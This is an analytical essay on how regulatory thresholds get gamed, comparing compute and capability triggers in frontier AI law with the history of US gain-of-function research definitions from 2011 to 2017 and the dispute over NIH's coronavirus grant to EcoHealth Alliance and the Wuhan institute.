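# Definitional gaming of capability thresholds in frontier AI regulation, with evidence from biosafety

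## What a regulatory threshold is and how a definition can be gamed

A regulatory threshold is a line in a rule above which duties apply. Governments have set thresholds for two kinds of work that could do very great harm: research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and the development of the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, though each law and company defines that term differently. A laboratory or company above a threshold may have to submit to review, run safety tests, report to an agency or stop work. Below it, they owe little or nothing, so people have good reason to care where the threshold lies and what its terms mean. Definitional gaming is shaping or interpreting a definition, or fitting an activity to it, so that the activity escapes duties the rule's makers meant to impose.

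Regulators in frontier AI and biosafety care about the chance of a catastrophe, but they can't measure that chance directly, and they can't wait for a catastrophe to reveal it. A rule therefore needs a test that people can apply beforehand. The test sets a threshold on a proxy, which is something easy to measure that stands in for the risk. Speed limits, for example, are meant to prevent crashes, but they restrict speed because drivers and police can measure it.

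### From computing to risk

The best-known proxy in AI rules is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers that a computer stores in a kind of scientific notation. It is easy to confuse a FLOP count with a chip's speed, which engineers give in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article, compares the FLOP count to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, FLOP per second is the car's speed.

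An Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, can perform 312 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week, according to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, set its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Reaching that in a week would take about 530,000 A100s running at full speed. The threshold in the European Union's AI Act is a tenth as high, at 10²⁵. Regulators and researchers disagree about which stages of training should count toward the total.

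Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. The argument for treating it as a sign of danger relies on a chain of correlations. More compute, along with more data and a larger model, lowers a model's loss, the amount of error in its predictions, in a regular pattern that researchers call a scaling law. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, meaning they do better at real tasks such as writing software. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it fails, partly because more people will be relying on it.

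Loss falls fairly smoothly as training compute increases, but capability improves less regularly. Small versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which may hide gradual progress towards right answers. They may well be right, but regulators often care about the all-or-nothing outcome. How much risk a capability creates depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how good the defences are.

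Heim and Koessler concede that training compute is a "very crude proxy for risk", but they think it is the best place to start because a developer can estimate it before training begins and an outsider, such as the company renting out the chips, can check it without seeing the model's design. Measures closer to the risk, such as tests of what a model can do, come later and cost more. Heim and Koessler therefore propose using compute as an initial filter. Crossing the threshold triggers notification and closer examination, and the safeguards the developer needs depend mostly on the results.

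### Rules, standards and the two kinds of error

Because a proxy is imperfect, a threshold will be both over-inclusive, catching harmless activity, and under-inclusive, missing dangerous activity. A speed limit of 30 catches a careful driver doing 35 on an empty road at dawn but allows another to do 29 past a school in thick fog. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, and only a better proxy reduces both. Heim and Koessler describe the options for AI as setting the threshold above, at or below the level of the most capable existing models. A threshold above that level may miss risky models, while one below it gives a margin of safety but burdens developers whose models turn out to be harmless.

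A lawmaker can also leave out the number, so that the road sign reads "drive at a reasonable speed". Lawyers call the numerical version a rule and the open-ended version a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the classic economic treatment, distinguishes them by when someone works out what safe driving means on a given road. Under a rule, the lawmaker does this before anyone drives, while under a standard, a court does it after the driver has acted. Rules therefore take more work to write, but standards take more work to follow and enforce, because each driver has to guess what the court will think and each court has to start afresh. So a rule is worth the extra work when the same conduct comes up repeatedly.

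Only a few companies train the largest AI models, and each new model differs from the last. By Kaplow's reasoning, this favours a standard over a rule. But much of what a standard requires is decided only after the event, which may be too late. Lawmakers have tended to combine rules and standards. Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise, and the European Commission can also place a model below that threshold in the same category using a list of broader criteria.

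People can game both numerical rules and standards. A numerical rule sets an exact limit, so they can stay just inside it. A standard has no exact limit, but they can argue over what its wording means, and they usually know far more about their own activity than the regulator does.

### What happens when people aim at the proxy

Proxies can also become less reliable once a rule depends on them. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, observed of monetary policy in 1975 that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once the authorities start using it for control. Central bankers had found that a measure of the money supply moved with inflation, and they tried to control inflation by controlling the measure. Banks responded by creating instruments that the measure did not count, according to the blog post *goodharts law or duck shoving* (2025). This was an early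 case of reclassification, which means moving an activity from a regulated category to an unregulated one without reducing its risk.

A measure can fail under Goodhart's law without anyone intending to undermine it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms behind the law. In one, someone pushes a measure into a range where its usual correlation with the goal does not hold. In another, someone with different aims exploits the measure on purpose. Only deliberate exploitation is gaming, but either mechanism leaves the regulator with a useless number.

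A dispute from late 2026 shows how early this worry now comes up. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers adopt a shared measure one step further along the chain than compute. The measure is perplexity, which expresses a model's loss after pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. Developers could agree on limits based partly on perplexity and wait to cross each one until they could better understand and monitor their models. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the rival company Anthropic, replied within a fortnight in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea but saw three drawbacks to basing limits on loss.

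One problem is that loss after pretraining leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good answers. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a broad measure of capability. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技 on Kaplan's post, compares o3 with GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also argued that a developer could very easily make its loss figure look worse without weakening the model, and that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers the riskier stage. The comparison between models rests on measurements, but the rest is a forecast about how companies would behave under a limit that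 does not yet exist, and it comes from a competitor of the company that proposed the limit. The forecast is still plausible, and much the same thing happened to the money supply.

### What sets off the duties

Compute is one of three kinds of trigger in AI rules. A compute trigger can be general or apply to one field. For example, Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

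A capability trigger is a level of ability, for example at hacking, at which safeguards begin to apply to a model. AI companies set many of these for themselves in safety frameworks, which are published documents that pair each capability threshold with the protections it requires. Capability is more closely related to risk than compute is, but it has to be tested, and the result depends on which test is used and how hard the tester tries to get the model's best performance. Heim and Koessler note that a developer might adjust a model's score on a particular benchmark to avoid regulation without changing its abilities much. This is harder to do with compute because, with a given training method, less compute generally means a weaker model.

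Other triggers depend on the class of model or developer, such as whether a model is general-purpose or how much revenue its developer earns. The EU's Digital Services Act uses this type of trigger for online platforms, placing special duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Size is easy to check, and using it as a trigger keeps burdens off small firms. But it is a weak indicator of what a particular model can do, and a small company with a dangerous model may fall outside the rule.

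Biosafety rules have two main kinds of trigger, which differ much as legal rules and standards do. Some rules use a list of agents. US regulations name certain pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, and a laboratory that wants to hold one must register with the government. Checking a freezer against a list is simple, but the list cannot include a pathogen that nobody has made or discovered yet. Other policies describe an experiment's expected result. The US health department's 2017 framework for reviewing research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, known as the P3CO framework, covers work expected to produce a pathogen that is likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent as a result of enhancement. This description can cover a virus that is not on any list, but applying it requires a forecast, and the people best placed to make that forecast are usually the scientists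 who want to do the experiment.

### Four things that can happen to a definition

A risky activity usually ends up outside a rule in one of four ways: lawmakers or officials narrowed the definition while writing it, people disputed the meaning of an unchanged text, somebody designed a product to fall below the threshold, or the definition missed something nobody foresaw. The result can look identical in all four cases, but "gaming" is an accusation about purpose as well as effect. To support it, a critic needs to show that the activity still carries the risk the rule's makers had in mind, and that somebody moved it outside the rule to avoid the duties.

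Narrowing is the easiest to see, because drafts are often public and anyone can compare them, but it is also the hardest to condemn on the drafts alone. Legislators cut definitions back to win votes, to spare small firms or to correct over-inclusion, and deciding what a law covers is their job. Lobbying for a smaller definition is also lawful and ordinary. The case for calling it gaming gets stronger if the record shows that those who would have borne the duties supplied the new wording, that the activities cut out were as risky as those left in, and that the official reason for the change doesn't explain where the new line fell. Letters, emails and successive drafts can establish these facts, which can't be inferred from a shorter definition alone.

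In a disputed reading, the rule's wording stays the same, but people disagree about whether it fits the facts. Suppose a policy covers experiments that are likely to make a virus more transmissible. One scientist sincerely expects no such effect and says so on the form. Another expects the effect but gives the same answer to avoid a review. If the virus does become more transmissible, that is weak evidence of dishonesty, because honest forecasts are often wrong. Even experts with no stake in the answer can disagree about what counts as "likely".

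The main way to tell the two scientists apart is to look at evidence from before the dispute began. It may show whether they held the same reading when it went against their interests, and whether they told the regulator about the doubtful facts and asked for guidance or left those facts out. Private messages in which people admit that the duty applies, while their public filings deny it, would be close to decisive, but outsiders rarely see such messages unless a court or a legislature compels their release. Until then, "disputed reading" is the fair description, however convenient the reading is for one side.

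Designing a product to fit under a limit tends to leave better evidence of intent. If a product's specification falls just below a published number, and its maker changed it soon after the number appeared, the fit is not an accident, and sometimes the maker says so openly. But intent to fit under a limit doesn't prove gaming, because complying also means fitting under it. A driver who slows from 35 to 29 to get under a limit of 30 has done what the sign was for. The question is then whether the redesigned product can still do what the regulator feared. The threshold worked if the change removed the dangerous ability; otherwise, the maker has only reclassified the product.

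An unforeseen gap is, at first, unintended. The law review article on compute thresholds cites estimates that better algorithms are equivalent to a doubling in training compute about every nine months. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP to train would need only about a sixteenth as much three years later, well below a threshold that once covered it. Heim and Koessler call this "natural progress rather than active circumvention", which seems right for a developer who adopts a better method because it is better. The description would no longer fit if the developer chose the method to stay under the threshold, or learned of the gap and worked to keep regulators from closing it.

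## The US definitions of risky pathogen research, 2011 to 2017

In 2011 two research groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass between ferrets through the air. People caught H5N1 mainly through close contact with birds, and it killed an estimated 60% of those infected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). If the altered virus spread among people as it did among ferrets, an escape from a laboratory could start a pandemic.

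The United States already regulated H5N1 as a select agent, so laboratories that held it needed physical security and FBI checks on their staff. Those regulations do not apply to research information, according to NIH's *Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* (2014). They also did not require funders to consider beforehand whether creating a new virus was worth the risk. The dispute therefore began after the experiments were over, when the two papers were awaiting publication. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), its advisory panel on such research, for advice. The board looked into redacting the papers, found legal and logistical barriers, and recommended publishing revised versions in full, according to NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016). Flu researchers meanwhile suspended this kind of work for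 about a year, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

Between 2012 and 2017, US officials wrote three main definitions of the pathogen research that needed closer scrutiny. Each new definition corrected a fault in the previous one.

### Two lists

The first definition combined a list of agents with a list of effects. It appeared in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), which dealt with "dual use research of concern". Dual-use research is legitimate work whose results could also serve to do harm. Under the policy, federal agencies had to search their own projects for work that met three conditions:

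- It involved one of 15 agents and toxins, among them Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and highly pathogenic avian influenza.
- It produced, aimed to produce or was "reasonably anticipated to produce" one of seven effects. These included making the agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it to resist drugs or immunity, and changing which species it infects.
- Its results could be "directly misapplied to pose a significant threat with broad potential consequences".

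The ferret experiments would have met the first two conditions easily. But the list included only one other kind of influenza virus, the reconstructed 1918 strain, and no coronaviruses. SARS was missing although it had caused an international outbreak in 2003. MERS, a related and deadlier virus, was missing because scientists did not identify it until later in 2012. The drafters had chosen the agents that posed the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, so the list was a poor guide to which viruses would be worst in an accident.

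The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, added a review before funding in February 2013. At first it applied only to proposals that might make H5N1 transmissible between mammals by respiratory droplets, and it was later extended to similar work on H7N9, another bird flu virus. This scope more or less described the experiments that had caused the controversy. The NSABB Working Group's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a draft report to the full board, called it "quite narrow". Only a handful of projects went through the review.

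In September 2014 the government gave universities and other research institutions duties matching those of the agencies, using the same two lists. Officials had asked the public whether to widen the scope. Of the 18 comments on the question, 11 favoured the proposed scope or a narrower one and seven favoured a wider one, according to the *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). One commenter suggested dropping the list of agents and reviewing any research expected to have one of the seven effects. OSTP kept the list because such oversight would be new to many institutions, and promised to reconsider later. This reason concerned workload and did not address whether the unlisted pathogens were safer. The health department acknowledges in ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*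 that research outside the lists may also be of concern. An institution could choose to review such work, but the federal government would not oversee it.

The 2014 policy closed one gap by requiring any institution that took federal money for life sciences to review all its work on the 15 agents, including work funded by others. But it applied only to agents that had not been attenuated, or weakened, which left another gap. Officials took the approved weakened strains from an existing list of exclusions.

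### The funding pause

The second definition followed 23 days later, on 17 October, when the U.S. Government (2014) stopped releasing new funds for projects "reasonably anticipated to confer attributes to influenza, MERS, or SARS viruses" that would give the virus "enhanced pathogenicity and/or transmissibility in mammals via the respiratory route". Pathogenicity is the ability to cause disease. Federal laboratories had mishandled dangerous agents, including anthrax, that summer. None of the incidents involved gain-of-function experiments, but they weakened the assumption that a good laboratory would contain an enhanced virus.

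This wording dropped most of the 15 agents but covered the two coronaviruses and, as a footnote in the official guidance specified, any influenza virus. It reduced the seven effects to two, and "and/or" meant that either was enough. The effects had to occur in "mammals," which included mice. "Enhanced" compared the new virus only with the one the scientists had started from, so the definition set no minimum level of danger and covered even a mild flu strain made somewhat less mild.

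The first difficulty was with MERS research. The virus did not readily make ordinary laboratory mice ill, so researchers were adapting it to mice to test vaccines and drugs. Because the adapted virus was more harmful in a mammal, the pause covered this work while MERS was still infecting people in the Middle East. KBIA (2014) reported that Matthew Frieman, a MERS researcher at the University of Maryland, called it "potentially the worst time" for a pause. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, told NSABB that the stop-work order she received also covered projects that included surveillance of circulating flu viruses.

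An exclusion in the pause should have helped her. The pause did not apply to characterising or testing natural viruses, unless the tests would be expected to make them more dangerous. That November, the U.S. Government (2014) confirmed in a list of questions and answers that flu surveillance should generally continue. The pause also did not cover computer modelling or work on isolated genes, neither of which produces an infectious virus. But at NSABB's meeting in May 2016, Ryan Ritterson of Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that assessed the risks and benefits for the government, said many researchers had stopped work without knowing whether the pause covered them.

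Some of the over-inclusion came from how officials applied the text. According to the NSABB Working Group, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most such research, read the wording fairly broadly and at first paused more projects than it later found to be within scope. It sent 18 letters to 14 institutions asking scientists to assess whether the pause applied to their projects, and NIH then discussed the experiments with them. Work under contracts stopped, but the pause was voluntary for existing grants.

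Projects inside the definition could still go ahead if the head of the funding agency found them urgently necessary for public health or national security. KRCU's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014) reports that NIH had exempted all five MERS mouse projects and two flu studies by December 2014. Official documents often use the resulting count of 18 projects paused and seven exempted, but the final figures were higher. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, told reporters in December 2017 that the moratorium had paused 21 projects and that ten had later received exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. TheBlaze (2017), citing the New York Times, reported that five of the ten were on flu and five on MERS. The three later exemptions therefore all went to flu research.

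The MERS exemptions are good evidence that the definition was too wide. At a public meeting that December, the scientists mainly argued that their changes made the virus more harmful to mice but probably not to people. This persuaded Thomas Inglesby of the UPMC Center for Health Security, a prominent critic of the bird flu experiments, who thought it reasonable to end the moratorium on coronavirus work because nobody was trying to make those viruses more contagious in humans. But their argument was about what the moratorium should cover. Strictly, the exemption was for dangerous and urgent work, and NIH seems to have used it partly to release work that few people had thought very dangerous. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, whose laboratory had done one of the ferret studies, asked the government for a better definition instead of applying for an exemption.

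### Two criteria joined by "and"

NSABB spent much of the funding pause working on a definition. Its working group first observed that gain-of-function research is a huge and mostly harmless category, since biologists routinely change genes to see what an organism gains or loses. The group proposed extra review for a small subset, defined by the pathogen an experiment would produce. OSTP adopted the idea in January 2017, and HHS put it into effect through the P3CO framework that December, when the funding pause ended.

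HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) defines a potential pandemic pathogen as one that is both "likely highly transmissible and likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread" among people and "likely highly virulent and likely to cause significant morbidity and/or mortality in humans". A potential pandemic pathogen counts as enhanced if it results from increasing a pathogen's transmissibility, virulence or both. Research went to department-level review if it was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen.

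The new definition dropped the list of agents. It applied to danger to people rather than to mammals in general, so it no longer covered the mouse work. It also set an absolute level of danger, whereas the pause had been based only on a change. The "and" meant that the finished pathogen had to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, but the experiment did not have to increase both traits. The working group had explained that making an already highly virulent natural virus highly transmissible was enough.

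The table applies the three definitions to four kinds of work that came up in the debate.

| Kind of work | Dual-use policies, 2012 and 2014 | Funding pause, 2014 | P3CO framework, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making H5N1 spread between mammals through the air | Inside | Inside | Inside if the virus would probably spread widely among people and remain highly virulent |
| Adapting MERS virus to mice | Outside, as MERS was not listed | Inside | Outside, unless the virus would also probably spread widely among people |
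| Making Ebola virus spread through the air | Inside | Outside | Inside, on the same test as H5N1 |
| Growing high-yield flu strains for vaccines | Inside only for a listed flu virus and a listed effect | Inside if the strain would be more harmful or transmissible in mammals | Outside |

The last row depends on an explicit exclusion. In 2017, HHS wrote that pathogens modified in the course of surveillance, or of developing and producing vaccines, "are not considered to be enhanced PPPs" (potential pandemic pathogens). Natural pathogens were also outside the definition, "regardless of their pandemic potential", though an enhanced version could fall within it. The working group's May 2016 draft said only that it was "generally anticipated" that surveillance and vaccine work would not count, which left room for exceptions that the 2017 wording does not allow.

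The scientists' case for narrow wording rests largely on what happened in 2014. Manufacturers update flu vaccines every year, and a high-growth strain is by definition a virus that has gained a function. Surveillance teams have to handle whatever is circulating. If each such project had to wait for a panel in Washington, the delay might lead to more deaths than the review prevented. Researchers made this case openly, at public meetings, and the wording that followed fits most of their complaints. So the record doesn't show gaming. Officials narrowed the definition partly at the request of people who would have had to comply with it, but they did so to fix over-inclusion that even a leading critic acknowledged in the case of MERS.

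The complaints explain the requirement for two extreme traits less well. Gryphon Scientific had found that for some strains even a moderate increase in transmissibility or pathogenicity might be a concern, but the framework covered moderate increases only if the resulting virus was extreme in both respects. HHS also did not define "highly" numerically. Covid-19 caused the worst pandemic in a century, but by one estimate its death rate in the United States is 1.1%, far below H5N1's, and whether such a virus is "highly virulent" is a matter of opinion. NSABB (2023) later concluded that the definitions were "too narrow" because they overemphasised pathogens likely to be extreme in both respects.

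Critics also object that the exclusions for vaccine work and surveillance depend on why somebody modified a virus, though an escaped virus is equally dangerous whatever its makers intended. The exclusions matter only where the work has altered a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence, since otherwise there would be nothing to exclude. "Activities associated with developing and producing vaccines" is a broad phrase, and much basic virology has some association with a future vaccine. On this view, the framework could end up governing only those enhancements that nobody could connect with a vaccine or with surveillance. The critics seem right about the text, and HHS could have met their objection by keeping the working group's word "generally". The wording doesn't show whether funders actually stretched the exclusions that far.

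Other critics thought the framework too permissive. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, objected that it required only that a project's risks be "justified" in comparison with its benefits, so a project could pass without a finding that the benefits outweighed the risks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, called the formal review "a small step forward" but thought that it should disallow such experiments and that the limits should also apply to privately funded research. The framework covered only research that HHS was considering for funding. Gryphon later estimated that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector.

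### Who made the referral

Under P3CO, a project reached the department's reviewers only if the agency proposing to fund it sent it there. The agency, usually NIH, first put the proposal through ordinary scientific review, then decided whether the work was reasonably anticipated to involve an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. If so, it had to refer the proposal to a department-level group with expertise in science, security, law and ethics. The group could recommend approval, changes or refusal, but the agency made the final decision.

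The reviewers therefore had no say over projects that the agency judged to be outside the definition. The seven effects from 2012 survived almost unchanged in the P3CO framework as reasons for reviewers to take "extra care", but they applied only after a referral. For example, an experiment expected to help a virus evade immunity would get extra care only if the agency had already decided that the result met both criteria.

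A sensible argument for leaving the first decision with the funder is that its staff know the science and can question the researchers. The working group considered NIAID's procedure during the pause rigorous, but noted that it lacked the security, legal and ethical expertise of a departmental review. A funder also has an interest in the research it has chosen to support. OSTP's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017) encouraged agencies to reduce perceived conflicts of interest by putting oversight in offices that did not report to the head of the unit proposing the funding. The guidance was not binding, and only HHS adopted a review process under it. HHS conducted the review at department level but left referral to the funding agency.

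By November 2022 the department had reviewed three projects and approved all of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2022). Two dated from 2013 and had been subject to the pause. The department reviewed them in 2018, and they ended in 2019. It approved the third with extra safeguards, but the researchers then switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen.

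The new framework appears to have changed more than Collins suggested when he described it as "just a way of regularizing the process" and not a particularly significant change. The 2014 wording had stopped 21 projects, and only two of those went on to department-level review under the 2017 wording. The comparison is rough, because some of the others may have finished, changed course or lost their funding in the meantime. Even so, the two definitions are unlikely to have been very similar, since the 2017 one sent only three projects to that review in five years and the 2014 one caught 21 almost at once.

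Three projects is also roughly what one would expect if the drafters were right that very little research is dangerous enough to need this review. The number is equally consistent with funders reading "likely" and "highly" strictly, or with scientists avoiding experiments that would qualify. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing which projects the agencies considered and did not refer. The Congressional Research Service could not find public figures even for the number of projects that researchers withdrew after a referral. Most decisions not to refer attracted no attention. The main exception was a grant to EcoHealth Alliance for coronavirus research with a laboratory in Wuhan. NIH maintained that the grant was outside both the pause and the P3CO framework.

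## The coronavirus grant to EcoHealth Alliance and the Wuhan institute

EcoHealth Alliance was a New York nonprofit that studied how diseases pass from wildlife to people. In May 2014 NIAID awarded it a grant, eventually worth about $3.7 million, to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would start infecting humans. Part of the money went to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a leading Chinese laboratory, where the virologist Zhengli Shi led the experiments. The funding pause began less than five months after the award.

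The grant became famous because Covid-19 first appeared in Wuhan, but the dispute over it does not settle where the pandemic came from. In an October letter to Congress, NIH (2021) wrote that the bat viruses studied under the grant "are not and could not have become SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes Covid-19, because they are genetically too distant from it. Even U.S. Right to Know, a campaigning group that sued NIH for its records and strongly criticises its oversight, accepts this. The genetic comparison covers only the viruses that EcoHealth reported, so it can't rule out an accident with another virus at the institute. A breach of the grant's terms would not be evidence that such an accident happened.

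### The decision of 2016

In May 2016 EcoHealth sent NIAID its progress report for the grant's second year, disclosing that the Wuhan team had already built two chimeric viruses from bat coronaviruses related to SARS. Chimeric viruses combine genetic material from more than one virus. EcoHealth wanted to test the two it had disclosed and to build others related to MERS.

NIAID (2016) replied on 28 May that the grant "may include" research subject to the pause, and that the agency could not release the next year's money until it had settled the question. It gave EcoHealth 15 days to send its own determination, with reasons. EcoHealth had to say whether each proposed hybrid was reasonably anticipated to be more harmful or transmissible in mammals than natural MERS virus, and whether the two existing hybrids were more harmful or transmissible than natural SARS virus. If the pause applied, EcoHealth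 could redesign the work or drop it.

EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, answered on 8 June with arguments reported in U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* (September 2025). He wrote that the existing hybrids were "SARS-like" viruses, not SARS, and that nobody had shown that their main parent, a bat virus called WIV1, infected people or made them ill. He also cited a 2015 study led by Ralph Baric, a coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina, in which the SARS virus became less infectious when it carried a gene from WIV1. In Daszak's view, this "strongly suggests" that the new hybrids would not be more harmful in animals. He wrote that the MERS-like hybrids were highly unlikely to cause disease because they were so distant from the deadly human strain. He offered to stop work if any hybrid grew much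 better than expected.

An informal committee of NIH scientists then considered the case by email. Linda Lambert, who ran NIAID's respiratory diseases branch, wrote that the SARS-like hybrids were "technically not covered by the pause". She saw more potential for gain of function in the MERS work but thought Daszak had the right stopping rules. Several colleagues replied that they had no concerns. One of them then asked whether any of the money was going to China, and the grant's program officer, Erik Stemmy, told her that most of it was.

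The same exchange raised a second definition, that of a "select agent", which included SARS virus. Dennis Dixon, another branch chief, said that a hybrid of a select agent and another virus would need approval from the select agent program. Stemmy told him that the WIV1 hybrids contained a single SARS gene. Dixon replied that the work "should be OK" if the gene was not the sole cause of disease, and nobody checked with the program. The government changed the select agent rules in 2023 to name some SARS-like hybrids, which suggests that the earlier wording had left a gap.

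On 7 July 2016 NIAID told EcoHealth that the pause did not apply, because the agency did not reasonably anticipate that the hybrids would be more harmful or transmissible in mammals. Daszak wrote back that he was happy to hear "our Gain of Function spending pause has been lifted". This sounds like an admission that the work was gain-of-function research, but he may only have meant that NIAID was releasing the money.

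### The growth condition

NIAID attached a condition to its decision, adapted from Daszak's offer. If any hybrid's growth exceeded its parent virus's by more than "1 log", or tenfold, EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with these viruses immediately and send NIAID the data. In 2018, after the P3CO framework had replaced the pause, NIAID reviewed the grant again and decided that the framework did not apply either. It kept a version of the growth condition and warned that a virus exceeding the limit might need departmental review.

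Both policies relied on forecasts, but the growth limit applied to what the experiment produced. It was only a proxy, because a virus can grow well without spreading easily. NIAID also depended on the Wuhan institute to measure growth and on EcoHealth to report the result.

The Wuhan team's work in the grant's fifth year (June 2018 to May 2019) tested the condition. The team infected mice that carried a human receptor, the protein through which these viruses enter human cells. After two weeks, five of the seven mice given WIV1 were alive, compared with two of the eight given one of the hybrids, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic's *An Evaluation of the Evidence Surrounding EcoHealth Alliance, Inc.'s Research Activities* (2024). Baric told the subcommittee's investigators that these numbers should show a statistical difference. The difference in survival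 alone does not meet the usual standard for statistical significance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives about a 13% chance of a difference at least this large if the two viruses were equally deadly. But the condition concerned growth, and NIH concluded after reviewing the results that growth had exceeded the tenfold limit, which EcoHealth disputed.

EcoHealth's report on that year was due by the end of September 2019, but NIH did not receive it until 3 August 2021. Daszak said that NIH's online system had locked EcoHealth out. NIH searched its activity logs, help-desk records and emails and found no evidence of this. NIH also took almost two years to follow up on the missed deadline, although department policy required it to do so within 30 days, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively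 Monitor* (2023). During that time, NIH terminated, reinstated and then suspended the grant.

EcoHealth also argued in its defence that it had already notified NIH by describing the same experiment in its previous report, in April 2018. Lawrence Tabak, NIH's principal deputy director, testified that NIH had concluded there were two separate experiments. The original laboratory notebooks might settle the matter, but EcoHealth could not get them from Wuhan. Daszak relied on a call in which Shi had told him there was only one experiment, but he had no record of the call.

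Even if Shi was right, it is hard to see how the 2018 report could have notified anyone of a breach. Stemmy recalled that neither NIAID nor, it seemed, Daszak had thought it showed growth above the limit. The HHS Office of Inspector General also rejected the idea that an annual report counts as immediate notification, although it found that NIAID had never clearly defined how or how soon EcoHealth should report.

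In its October 2021 letter, NIH told Congress that the hybrid had made mice sicker than WIV1 had. NIH called this "an unexpected result" that the researchers had not set out to achieve, and said that EcoHealth had failed to report it right away.

### One experiment under three definitions

People arguing publicly about the grant mostly disputed whether it had paid for "gain-of-function research", and treated the phrase as having one meaning. The grant had paid for such research in the ordinary sense. Until at least July 2021, an NIH web page defined gain-of-function research as a type that "modifies a biological agent so that it confers new or enhanced activity". A hybrid that makes mice sicker than its parent did easily fits this definition, and Tabak agreed in January 2024 that the experiment met the "generic, broad description". Meeting such a broad definition is little evidence of danger,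 and NIH warned on the same page that not all such research carries the same risk.

The P3CO framework was much narrower, covering only research expected to produce a pathogen that would probably be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. NIH said the research did not qualify because the bat viruses "had not been shown to infect humans". This was a weak reason, because the framework depended on what the finished virus was likely to do, and a lack of evidence about its parent viruses does not show that it would be harmless. Another study by Baric's team, published a few months before NIAID's 2016 decision, had concluded that the WIV1 group could infect people directly and might spread among them to a limited extent.

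NIH's answer was probably still correct. "Limited" spread is well short of "highly transmissible", and an experiment on how ill mice become does not show how a virus would pass between people. The investigator who questioned Anthony Fauci, NIAID's former director, for the subcommittee's Republican majority also agreed that the experiment did not meet the P3CO definition.

The 2014 pause is the hardest rule to apply to the grant. It covered any research expected to enhance a flu, MERS or SARS virus in mammals, even slightly. Whether that included the grant depends on which viruses count as SARS or MERS viruses, what they are compared with to decide whether they were "enhanced", and what a sensible scientist would have expected in the summer of 2016.

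NIH's defenders can make a strong case on the last point. A forecast should be judged on what people knew at the time. Nobody had documented a human infection with WIV1, and the one experiment that Daszak described in detail suggested that the hybrids would be weaker. NIAID noticed the problem, held back the money, asked for an explanation and circulated it to more than a dozen scientists. The growth condition covered the possibility that the forecast was wrong. On this view, the mouse result shows only that it was wrong.

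Critics argue that the words plainly covered the work. According to U.S. Right to Know, Richard Ebright, the Rutgers molecular biologist who also criticised the P3CO framework, said it was a "deliberate misrepresentation" for Lambert to claim that the pause did not "technically" apply. The pause named "SARS viruses", and a hybrid of close SARS relatives, built to test how well it infects mammals, is close to what the pause was mainly meant to cover. If being "SARS-like" were enough to exempt a virus, a laboratory could do almost any experiment on the family as long as it avoided the 2003 virus itself.

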